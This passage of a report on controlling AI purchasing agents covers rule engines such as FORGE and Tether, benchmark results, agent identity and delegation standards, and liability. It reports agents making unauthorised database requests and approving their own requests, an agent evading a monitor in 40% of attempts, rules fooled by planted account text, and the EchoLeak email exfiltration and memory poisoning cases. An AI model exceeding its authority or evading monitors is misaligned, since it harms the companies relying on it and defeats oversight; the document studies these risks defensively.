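deny(A) :- email(A, R), carries(A, S), S != R.
```

The first line marks a quotation as carrying supplier *S*'s price. The second passes that mark to anything that depends on the quotation, through any number of copies and summaries. The third blocks an email to supplier *R* if it carries another supplier's price.

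### FORGE and rules across agents

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which enforces Datalog rules of this kind while agents work. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action takes effect, FORGE traces those links backwards and evaluates the rules. As in Cedar, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it.

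The links can run from one agent to another. If one agent reads a quotation and sends a summary to a second agent that negotiates with suppliers, the confidential-price rule still applies to the second agent's emails. The researchers tested rules across agents on a drug-safety system of five agents that need a supervisor's approval before they consult a government database. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and every run with FORGE still reached the correct answer. FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, mostly because agents had to ask for approval and try again after a refusal.

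Tracking data can block legitimate actions when the software can't tell which text the model used. FORGE treats a model's output as depending on everything in its context. Under the rule above, an agent that had read two suppliers' quotations could therefore no longer email either supplier. To avoid this, the manufacturer could use a separate negotiating agent for each supplier, or write a narrower rule about what the email contains.

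Tests on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks with planted instructions, show how much this choice matters. All four versions in the table also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Only the tools that the task seems to need | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, blocking consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |
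| FORGE, checking where each action's details came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under the narrower FORGE policy as under the broad one, with almost the same protection. But a list of permitted tools, a much simpler defence, stopped most of the attacks and allowed more ordinary work than either policy. A company might well accept more failed tasks in exchange for FORGE's additional two percentage points of protection when paying suppliers, but probably not when comparing carriers' prices.

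Business rules gave better results. In simulated customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The airline results varied by model, with GPT-5.2 gaining 14.5 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro losing 1.5.

The median rule check took less than a millisecond, even with 32 agents working at once. With the narrower policy, the median AgentDojo run took about 6% longer, but the mean run time rose by 30%, from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds, so some runs must have slowed down considerably.

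FORGE has two gaps that matter for the foundry's weekly limit. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so whoever writes the limit has to handle the dates by hand. FORGE also waits only until its record includes everything that may have influenced the action, which excludes another agent's simultaneous order. The two agents' shared total would therefore still need the single-step update described earlier.

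### Tether and labels that follow files

An agent that can run programs may move data without calling any tool that a rule recognises. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each proposed command in a disposable copy of the file system and recording which files and network addresses it uses. The changes become permanent only if the rules allow them.

Tether attaches a label to each file and updates the label as data moves. Suppose an agent uploads a delivery report to a carrier's website, copies a confidential price list into the report, and then tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the report took on the price list's label when the agent copied the data. This works however many intermediate files the agent copies the data through.

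The researchers wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of their test policy, including that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can bring data labelled secret into the agent's context. These proofs are stronger evidence than any number of successful tests, but they apply to the rules, not to the software that works out what each command did. That software had gaps, and in a small test, an agent trying to get around the monitor succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third.

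The main evaluation replayed recorded runs of coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Anthropic's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave Auto Mode Tether's policy to read, it wrongly blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but caught slightly fewer harmful ones (89.2%).

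The perfect score covers only runs whose actions Tether can model. The researchers, who all have Google affiliations, also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so its false alarm rate may be higher on unfamiliar work. The replays can't show whether an agent would have found a permitted way to finish its task after a refusal. Sistla and colleagues give no figure for the delay, though they say their method of recording system activity slowed the experiments.

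For purchasing, the more serious problem is that Tether doesn't yet model what happens inside databases. An ERP system is built on a database, so Tether could block or allow the connection but couldn't follow a price from one supplier's record to another. It also doesn't count actions, which the researchers leave to future work, so it couldn't hold the third casting order.

### Do recorded attacks show that history helps?

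In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) asked whether rules about a run's history do better than simple rules on existing shared attack recordings. They replayed runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 sequences in which every step before the last looks harmless. No agent ran during the study, so it shows which recordings would have raised an alarm but not what an agent would have done next.

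They began with five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting something or paying someone. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, an older model, and 71.8% of the STAC sequences. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs, which is far too many for a control that blocks actions.

These results provide almost no evidence about the value of history. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so a rule such as "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. A list of risky words would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, for example, the five rules together caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

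A more specific rule did use the agent's earlier steps. In one pair of recordings, an agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, it pays a supplier whose account appears in those transactions, while in the other it pays an account that appears only in an email. The payment calls look alike, and only the earlier steps distinguish them.

When the researchers flagged only payments to accounts that didn't appear in earlier records, alarms on harmless banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. The narrower rule can't add alarms, because it flags a subset of the payments that the broader one flags. For the pump manufacturer, fewer interruptions may not be worth the additional missed attacks, since it can lose more from one stolen payment than from many unnecessary phone calls.

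The specific rule could also be evaded because it trusted any text laid out like an account record, including text from outsiders. The researchers could suppress 94% of its alarms this way. They then changed the rule to trust an account only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made, which stopped the evasion they tested. On recordings with no attempt to fool the monitor, both versions had the same detection rate and number of false alarms, so a company comparing them on its own past orders would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

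### What the benchmarks leave out

Approvals are missing partly because of how the benchmarks work. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent does the rest alone, so nobody can approve anything. To check whether approvals were simply hard to record, Kekatos and colleagues examined τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires agents to ask before changing a booking or an order.

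| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user messages per run | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Runs with an approval before the action that needs it | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |
| Runs labelled as attacks | Yes | Yes | No |

Recordings can therefore contain approvals, but the benchmark with many approvals has no labelled attacks. AgentDojo and STAC also have no real timestamps, so the researchers had to write short logs to test rules with time limits, such as consent that expires after 24 hours. MonPoly evaluated all of these logs correctly, which shows that its rule language can express such rules but not how often they would prevent harm.

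The purchasing limit in this section has the same problem. The public benchmarks used in these studies can't be used to measure how many harmful orders a weekly limit would catch, because their recordings don't show when each action happened.

### A test with supply deliveries

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors and includes a supply-delivery task. In this task, a simulated agent arranges military supplies by planning convoy routes, booking cross-border transit, keeping lists of goods, and dealing with depots, customs offices and a hired carrier.

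One monitor checks where goods and records may go, another checks the order and timing of events, and a third checks the meaning of written text. The monitors need to combine their information because harm can result from steps that could each be lawful by themselves. For example, a convoy might receive permission to use a humanitarian route and then take on other cargo. To detect this, the monitors need to consider the route, the earlier permission and the current description of the load together.

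The researchers tested the system on nine sequences that broke a rule and nine that didn't.

| Control | Violations that got through | Legitimate sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Rules for single calls | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Any one of the monitors | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| The best pair of monitors | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, refusing definite violations | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
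| All three, refusing suspected violations too | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

This supports checking several kinds of evidence together, but nine cases are too few to establish a failure rate. Even with no misses, the true rate could be as high as 30%. Tests on 400 computer-generated variations also produced no misses or false refusals, but the variations came from the same families of cases. The researchers also created the violations, the rules and the single-call control.

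A medical-evacuation version of the test had exactly the same results because the researchers matched each supply case to a medical one. This version shows that the method can be applied to another field with little new work, but it adds no independent evidence about how well the method performs.

The checks took about five millionths of a second per event in the supply test, excluding the language model and network. Refusals affected the work more. In 400 simulated medical missions, a planner that didn't know the rules broke a rule in 77% of them and always delivered the patient's record. With the monitors on, it broke no rules and delivered 85% of the records. It abandoned the rest because no permitted destination was available. A purchasing agent could similarly fail to place an order if every supplier with stock fails some rule.

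The researchers also found a serious mistake in their own separation of duties. The agent had access to the function that grants approvals, so it could approve its own request. They fixed this by recording who issued each approval and accepting only those from someone other than the requester. The pump manufacturer could have the same problem if its agent's ERP account can edit the approval field.

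### Harms that no rule describes

Supporters of formal rules can point out that the casting orders, the bank change and the leaked price all depend on recorded facts. A rule can identify each one exactly and give the same answer every time. A model judge might detect the same problems, but it might also miss one that it caught before.

Supplier choice is harder to control with rules. Suppose the agent collects three quotations and chooses the cheapest foundry, which is on the approved list and whose orders would stay within the weekly limit. An experienced buyer might think this a poor choice because the foundry delivered late twice last winter and has just lost its quality manager. The manufacturer could require a minimum on-time delivery rate, but that might exclude a good foundry whose only late deliveries followed a flood. Adding rules would take more facts into account but would not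 settle how much weight to give each one.

The supporters' best reply is that rules can require a sound process. The company could require three quotations and a buyer's approval before the agent gives a new foundry more than a tenth of the company's castings work. This would prevent some bad choices, but by sending the decision to a person, supporters concede that the choice itself needs judgement.

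Studies suggest that such cases are common in other kinds of work. In about 29% of STAC sequences, the harm lies in the content of a text or in how the agent handles it, which rules about actions can't assess. The same five general rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones in R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent behaviour. Sistla and colleagues found that 28% of runs in one of their benchmarks and 22% in the other required a judgement about the content. None of these figures comes from purchasing, where limits and approvals are more precise but the quality of a deal is often a matter of opinion.

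The manufacturer should therefore use formal rules for spending totals, required steps, separate approvals and confidential data, and have a buyer or a judge model review supplier choices. FORGE allows a rule to call a classifier, so both methods can share one enforcement point. A decision that depends on the classifier is only as reliable as the classifier, even though the rule itself is exact.

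### Purchasing records that could settle it

Researchers could measure how much harm each method catches if they had records of complete purchases, from the first stock reading to the delivery and invoice. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event, including the time, the person or agent responsible, the source of the data, the approval, and the state of the system before and after. Purchase records would also need the amount, the supplier's identity across all its account numbers, and the orders that other agents placed during the same period. Some of the data would come from suppliers, whose systems may not pass on the data's origin.

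Experienced buyers would have to label the results independently, without knowing what each control had flagged. They should judge each order twice, first on the information available when the agent placed it and again after delivery, because how an order turns out depends partly on chance events such as a lorry crash.

The researchers would then run single-action rules, history rules and model judges on the same recordings, and compare how many harmful purchases each caught and how many legitimate ones it blocked. They should follow this with live tests in a sandbox, because an agent refused a $24,000 order might wait a week, split it in two or try another supplier.

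If history rules caught nearly everything that the buyers agreed was harmful, a company could use its reviewers only for exceptions. If the rules passed many orders that the buyers agreed were bad, the control would have to include judgement. If the buyers disagreed with one another on half the supplier choices, neither a rule nor a model judge would have a reliable standard to meet.

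## Who can see and stop agents that work across companies?

A purchase involves at least two companies, and each may have its own agent. The pump manufacturer can read its own agent's trace and disable that agent's ERP account, but it can't do the same for a supplier's agent. It may also have little power to do so for an agent that its ERP vendor provides.

### One order for bearings

Suppose the plant needs 50 bearings at $45 each. The manufacturer's agent, parts-buyer, requests them for $2,250, and the checker allows the request. A second agent, which the ERP vendor built into its product, turns the request into a purchase order. The supplier sells these bearings in boxes of ten, so the vendor's agent should order five boxes, but it orders 50, which cost $22,500. The supplier's sales agent accepts the order and asks for payment in advance, and a payment service sends the money that afternoon.

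The manufacturer had given the vendor's agent the same $25,000 limit as parts-buyer, so no rule stopped the order. The accounts department paid before delivery, so it could not check the invoice against what arrived.

| Handover | Who holds the trace | Who can enforce a rule | Who can withdraw authority | What others can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parts-buyer to the vendor's agent | Manufacturer for the request, vendor for the conversion into boxes | Manufacturer and vendor | Vendor, and the manufacturer if the product has an off switch | The manufacturer can't see how the vendor's agent chose the quantity |
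| Vendor's agent to the sales agent | Vendor and supplier, each for its own agent | Vendor before sending, supplier before accepting | Manufacturer, by telling the supplier to refuse further orders | The supplier can't see the request for 50 bearings |
| Sales agent to the payment service | Supplier for the invoice, payment service for the payment | Payment service, until the money leaves | Manufacturer, by cancelling its payment instruction | The payment service can't see whether the quantity was right |

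The manufacturer could have caught this mistake on its own. Its ERP system stored both the request and the order, and a rule comparing the two in the same unit would have held the order. But the manufacturer needs the vendor's help to find out why the vendor's agent made the mistake and whether the agent will repeat it on another order, such as one for gaskets.

Disabling parts-buyer wouldn't stop the vendor's agent from sending more orders. Many companies would struggle to stop even their own agents. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites a survey by the software vendor Kiteworks in which 60% of organisations couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent.

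Reconstructing the order is also difficult. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that uses an existing software login with broad permissions. Two weeks after launch, auditors find orders that exceeded the agent's authority and changes to suppliers' bank details. The evidence is scattered among chat records, fragments of instructions and tool logs. In the bearings case, such records would belong to four companies.

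### Proving whom an agent represents

Before shipping, the supplier needs to know that the order came from the manufacturer and that the agent had authority to place it. A digital signature can establish that the order came from the manufacturer, if somebody reliable has confirmed that the signing key belongs to the manufacturer. To establish the agent's authority, the manufacturer has to state what the agent may do in a form that the supplier's software can check.

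Many companies fail at an earlier step by letting an agent use an employee's login. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a log may then show that the buyer's account placed an order, but not whether the buyer or an agent was using it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

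Software usually shows what it is allowed to do by presenting a token, a short piece of data issued by a system the recipient trusts. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, so a thief who copies an agent's token from a log file can place orders as that agent. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the agent to prove with each request that it also holds a secret key, which makes a stolen token much less useful.

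A properly signed order is only as trustworthy as the company behind it. In a comment on NIST's post, the security firm Hushmesh points out that relying on another company's agent also means relying on that company's staff, key storage and policy software. Hushmesh sells a different approach, but the problem is real. If an administrator at the manufacturer leaves the signing key where other staff can use it, the supplier could receive a correctly signed order that nobody with authority approved.

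### Narrowing and withdrawing authority

Authority should never grow as it passes from one agent to the next. If *A*ₖ is the set of actions that the agent at step *k* may take, then

*A*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ₖ.

The purchasing director lets parts-buyer spend up to $25,000 per order with approved suppliers until 31 December. To buy the bearings, parts-buyer needs to pass on much less authority than that. It could authorise the vendor's agent to place one order with one supplier by Friday, for no more than $2,500. The payment service could receive permission to pay up to $2,500 for that order. It would then have refused to send $22,500, even if the vendor's agent had ignored its own limit. Both limits are $250 above the $2,250 price so that a small price rise wouldn't block the order.

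The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, lists what useful delegation requires, drawing on work by the computer scientist Marc Stiegler. People must be able to delegate quickly, share only some of their permissions, let a recipient pass a permission on, combine permissions from different sources, and take a permission back. According to the Foundation, current online systems don't fully support this kind of delegation.

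OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access, can let one program act for another. But according to NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, it doesn't fully settle what happens in longer chains, where agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls agent C. A proposed standard called Transaction Tokens would carry the original permission along the chain, but it is designed for systems within one trusted domain, which a manufacturer and its supplier rarely share.

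Withdrawing authority can also take longer than a company expects. If the supplier checks only a token's signature and expiry time, it will keep accepting the token until it expires, even after the manufacturer has withdrawn it. An agent that places 20 orders an hour with one-hour tokens could place up to 20 more orders. Five-minute tokens would reduce that to one or two. The supplier could instead check every order with the manufacturer's system, but then no orders could go through while that system was down.

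Neither method would cancel the order for bearings. The supplier accepted it while the authority was still valid, so somebody has to ask the supplier to cancel it.

### What the protocols carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) could connect parts-buyer to the ERP system. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) explains that MCP relies on OAuth to grant access. Each order request would contain the supplier, part and quantity, and the OAuth token would show that the agent may create orders. OAuth permissions are often this broad, but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express a limit such as $2,500 if the software on both sides supports it. A tool request doesn't normally include the documents the agent read before choosing the quantity.

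The companies' agents can send each other messages through the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how others should identify themselves. The agents exchange tasks, progress updates and results without having to reveal their instructions, tools or reasoning. The supplier can therefore keep its lowest acceptable price secret, but the manufacturer can't learn why the sales agent accepted an unusually large order. One agent can ask another to cancel a task, but the other can refuse if it is too late.

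Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, uses signed mandates to record what a buyer has authorised. In the original version, an intent mandate sets the conditions under which an agent may buy while nobody is present, such as a price limit and a deadline. A cart mandate fixes the exact items and price. A payment mandate shows the payment network that an agent took part.

A mandate to pay this supplier up to $25,000 would have authorised the mistaken order, but a mandate for 50 bearings at no more than $2,500 would not. Neither mandate would show whether the plant needed the goods. The companies would also need to use the same reference number in all three protocols. Otherwise, an investigator would have to match the request, order and payment by hand.

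### The state of the standards

Standards bodies are working on many of these problems, but mostly as they arise within one company. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked for advice on basic questions, such as how an agent can prove it is authorised to take a particular action and how companies should revoke its keys. Their paper drew more than 600 responses, according to the conference listing for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

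NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles the following month. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these include giving agents their own identities and only minimal, temporary access, and keeping records that agents can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

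NIST plans to demonstrate agent identity and authorisation with commercially available products, and eventually to publish a practice guide. FedScoop reports that the demonstration will take place in a software-development setting. The February paper also suggested office work and security as possible settings, but not purchasing. It left external agents from untrusted sources for later, and a new supplier's sales agent could easily fall into that category. The listing for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still described the project as "planned".

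Other guidance is further along but less specific. In May, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, had published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March. Zuplo, which sells software for managing connections between systems, notes that neither the agencies' advice nor NIST's project binds most companies. A manufacturer signing a contract today therefore has to write most of its own terms.

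### When the vendor changes a component

Suppose the vendor's agent correctly converted bearing quantities into numbers of boxes for a year, then began making mistakes when the vendor rewrote the description of the agent's unit-conversion tool. The manufacturer had tested and approved the agent, but the vendor runs it and may not have announced the change. A new model, or an add-on from another company, could cause the same problem.

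A bill of materials could make some of these changes visible. It is an inventory of the components in a piece of software, and the trade publication TechInformed reports that the six agencies recommend one for work done by agents. An inventory of code alone would be too narrow. Hemingway (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Integrity*, lists seven kinds of component that an attacker could alter:

- the model
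- the data used to fine-tune it
- the documents it retrieves
- tool definitions
- prompt templates
- software libraries
- the benchmarks people use to evaluate it

The inventory is most useful when somebody discovers a bad component. In March 2026, attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to several model providers. Hemingway reports that the release put an estimated 500,000 credentials at risk. With a complete, current inventory, the manufacturer could check within minutes whether the vendor's agent used that release.

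Comparing this month's inventory with last month's could also reveal that the vendor had changed a tool description, but not that the agent now orders ten times too many bearings. Deb Banerjee of the security firm Anvilogic similarly argues in SupplyChainBrain's *Managing Vendor AI Agent Risk in the Supply Chain* that you can't predict from an inventory of code how an agent will respond to an invoice containing hidden instructions. Anvilogic sells security monitoring, which the article recommends, but there is good evidence for the argument. In 2025, researchers documented an attack called EchoLeak, in which an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send them confidential files by sending a single email, without replacing any component.

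False information in an agent's stored notes can also lead to bad recommendations. Banerjee describes an outsider who repeatedly feeds false market data to a vendor's agent. The agent saves the data and later recommends risky suppliers. The inventory might list the database that holds those notes, but it wouldn't show which notes were false.

The manufacturer should therefore ask for notice of changes and time to repeat its own tests. Vendors can reasonably reply that an urgent security fix can't wait for every customer. In those cases, the vendor could install the fix immediately and tell customers the same day. The agent could then go back to recommending orders until the manufacturer has tested it again.

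### The dispute over access

When 500 bearings arrive, the manufacturer will want the vendor's trace and a way to stop its agent. The vendor may refuse to share the trace because it contains confidential instructions, details that could help an attacker, or information about other customers. The supplier has an even stronger reason to withhold its sales agent's trace, which might show the lowest price the supplier would have accepted.

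Buyers can reply that the records they already have may be misleading. The six agencies describe an agent with too many permissions taking harmful actions under a trusted identity, which produces audit logs "that appear legitimate", as quoted by Zuplo. The supplier's log of the bearings order would also look normal, because the supplier did receive an order for 50 boxes.

Compliance costs burden smaller firms more than larger ones (Technology Policy Institute, 2026). Zhang adds that small suppliers often lack the compliance teams of large companies and the bargaining power to change contract terms. A supplier with 12 employees can't be expected to build a different logging system for each large customer. But good records would help it get paid if a buyer says its own agent lacked authority.

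The companies could share information in several ways.

| Arrangement | What it would reveal about the bearings | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shared log of every handover | The vendor's agent turned 50 bearings into 50 boxes | Companies may see prices and order volumes they don't need |
| Limited disclosure about a disputed order | The same change, once somebody asks | Each company chooses what to hand over, unless the contract lists the fields |
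| Independent auditor | Possibly the cause, if the vendor kept the full trace | An audit could cost more than the bearings |
| Incident notice under the contract | Other customers have had the same unit error | It works only if the vendor notices the error and recognises its importance |

Limited disclosure is the best starting point for most purchases. The contract could require each company to keep the messages it sent and received at every handover, with the order number, quantity, unit, price, software version and claimed authority. In a dispute, each company would provide those fields for that order only. This would identify the handover at which an order for 50 bearings became an order for 50 boxes, without revealing any company's negotiating limits.

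A vendor that makes only limited disclosures should also have to notify the manufacturer of incidents, because the manufacturer can't ask about errors it doesn't know exist. The contract needs to define an incident precisely, for example as any fault that could change a quantity, price or payee, and might give the vendor 24 hours to report one. Hiring an auditor makes sense for larger losses or repeated faults, since few companies would spend $30,000 investigating $20,250 of surplus bearings.

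Companies will probably find it easier to agree on stopping an agent than on sharing its trace. The manufacturer needs a switch that stops the vendor's agent from acting on the manufacturer's account, and a phone number that somebody answers at night. It doesn't need the power to shut the agent down for every customer. The supplier could likewise stop its sales agent from dealing with the manufacturer while the agent continued to serve other buyers.

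### Who pays for the surplus bearings?

In the United States, the manufacturer probably can't escape the order just because software placed it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, programs that act without human review ("electronic agents") can form contracts. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, regards a program as a tool of the person using it. Software therefore isn't an agent in the legal sense, and the manufacturer can't treat it as a disobedient employee who must bear the loss.

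The manufacturer might instead argue that it made a mistake. US contract law sometimes lets one side cancel a contract because of its own serious mistake, for example if the other side had reason to know about it. Suppose the sales agent had records showing that the manufacturer normally buys five boxes, but nobody at the supplier looked at them. Courts have not clearly settled whether data available to an AI agent gives its owner "reason to know" of such a mistake.

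In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority examined what the programmer had known and believed, and found no knowledge of the mistake. Those programs followed fixed rules, but the same test is harder to apply to a language model because its developer can't foresee each decision. The ruling also doesn't bind US courts.

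If the supplier can keep the money, the manufacturer may try to recover it from the ERP vendor. The contract will probably matter more than general law. *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, by Foley & Lardner, a US law firm that advises manufacturers, warns that standard contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid. If the manufacturer pays the vendor $12,000 a year and can't return the 450 surplus bearings, such a cap would leave it with at least $8,250 of the loss. A clause excluding consequential damages could also prevent it from recovering the cost of excess stock, urgent freight or a stopped assembly line.

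The manufacturer would also have to prove that the vendor caused the loss, and the vendor might blame a wrong unit in the manufacturer's catalogue or the company that installed the software. Foley & Lardner recommends contracts that say who must check the data, require the vendor to provide decision logs and help with audits, and say who pays if the override doesn't work. It also advises manufacturers to negotiate higher liability caps and exceptions to the exclusion of consequential damages. But a vendor charging $12,000 a year may reasonably refuse unlimited liability for orders worth millions, or charge more for accepting it.

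Zhang describes a transaction with a US buyer, a supplier under EU law, an Asian carrier and payment settled through a third jurisdiction. When the supplier is foreign, the contract should specify which law governs the sale. If the supplier is German, the UN convention on international sales of goods normally applies unless the parties exclude it, and some of its rules differ from US domestic law.

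### A joint exercise

The companies can agree in contracts to provide records and a way to stop an agent, but they won't know whether these work until they try to use them. They could test them in a joint exercise with one faulty transaction. The manufacturer, ERP vendor, supplier and payment service would connect test versions of their systems, and an organiser would secretly introduce a fault in one of them, such as a changed unit, a stolen token or an altered tool description.

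The agents would then carry out a purchase. Once somebody reported a problem, the companies would try to stop every remaining step and explain what had happened. The organiser would record how long each step took to stop, whether the order would have shipped in that time, and whether the companies identified the right cause.

The exercise could help settle the dispute over access to full traces. In the first round, the companies would share only the agreed handover fields. In the second, an auditor would also read the full traces. If the auditor rarely found anything important that wasn't in the handover fields, buyers would have a weak case for demanding full traces. But the fields might show only that the vendor's agent changed the quantity, but not why, so the vendor couldn't prevent a repeat. In that case, the contract should guarantee the auditor access to the traces.

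Some test rounds should begin on a Friday evening, because a support desk that answers in two minutes on a Tuesday morning may be closed when a payment goes wrong. Others should withdraw an agent's authority while an order is on its way to the supplier, to find out which company still accepts that authority.

An industry association could organise the exercise and publish the results without naming the companies. It should invite small suppliers and pay for their time, because many of the manufacturer's suppliers won't have a security team on call. If stopping an order takes four specialists and a shared dashboard, a foundry with 12 employees will need a simpler procedure.
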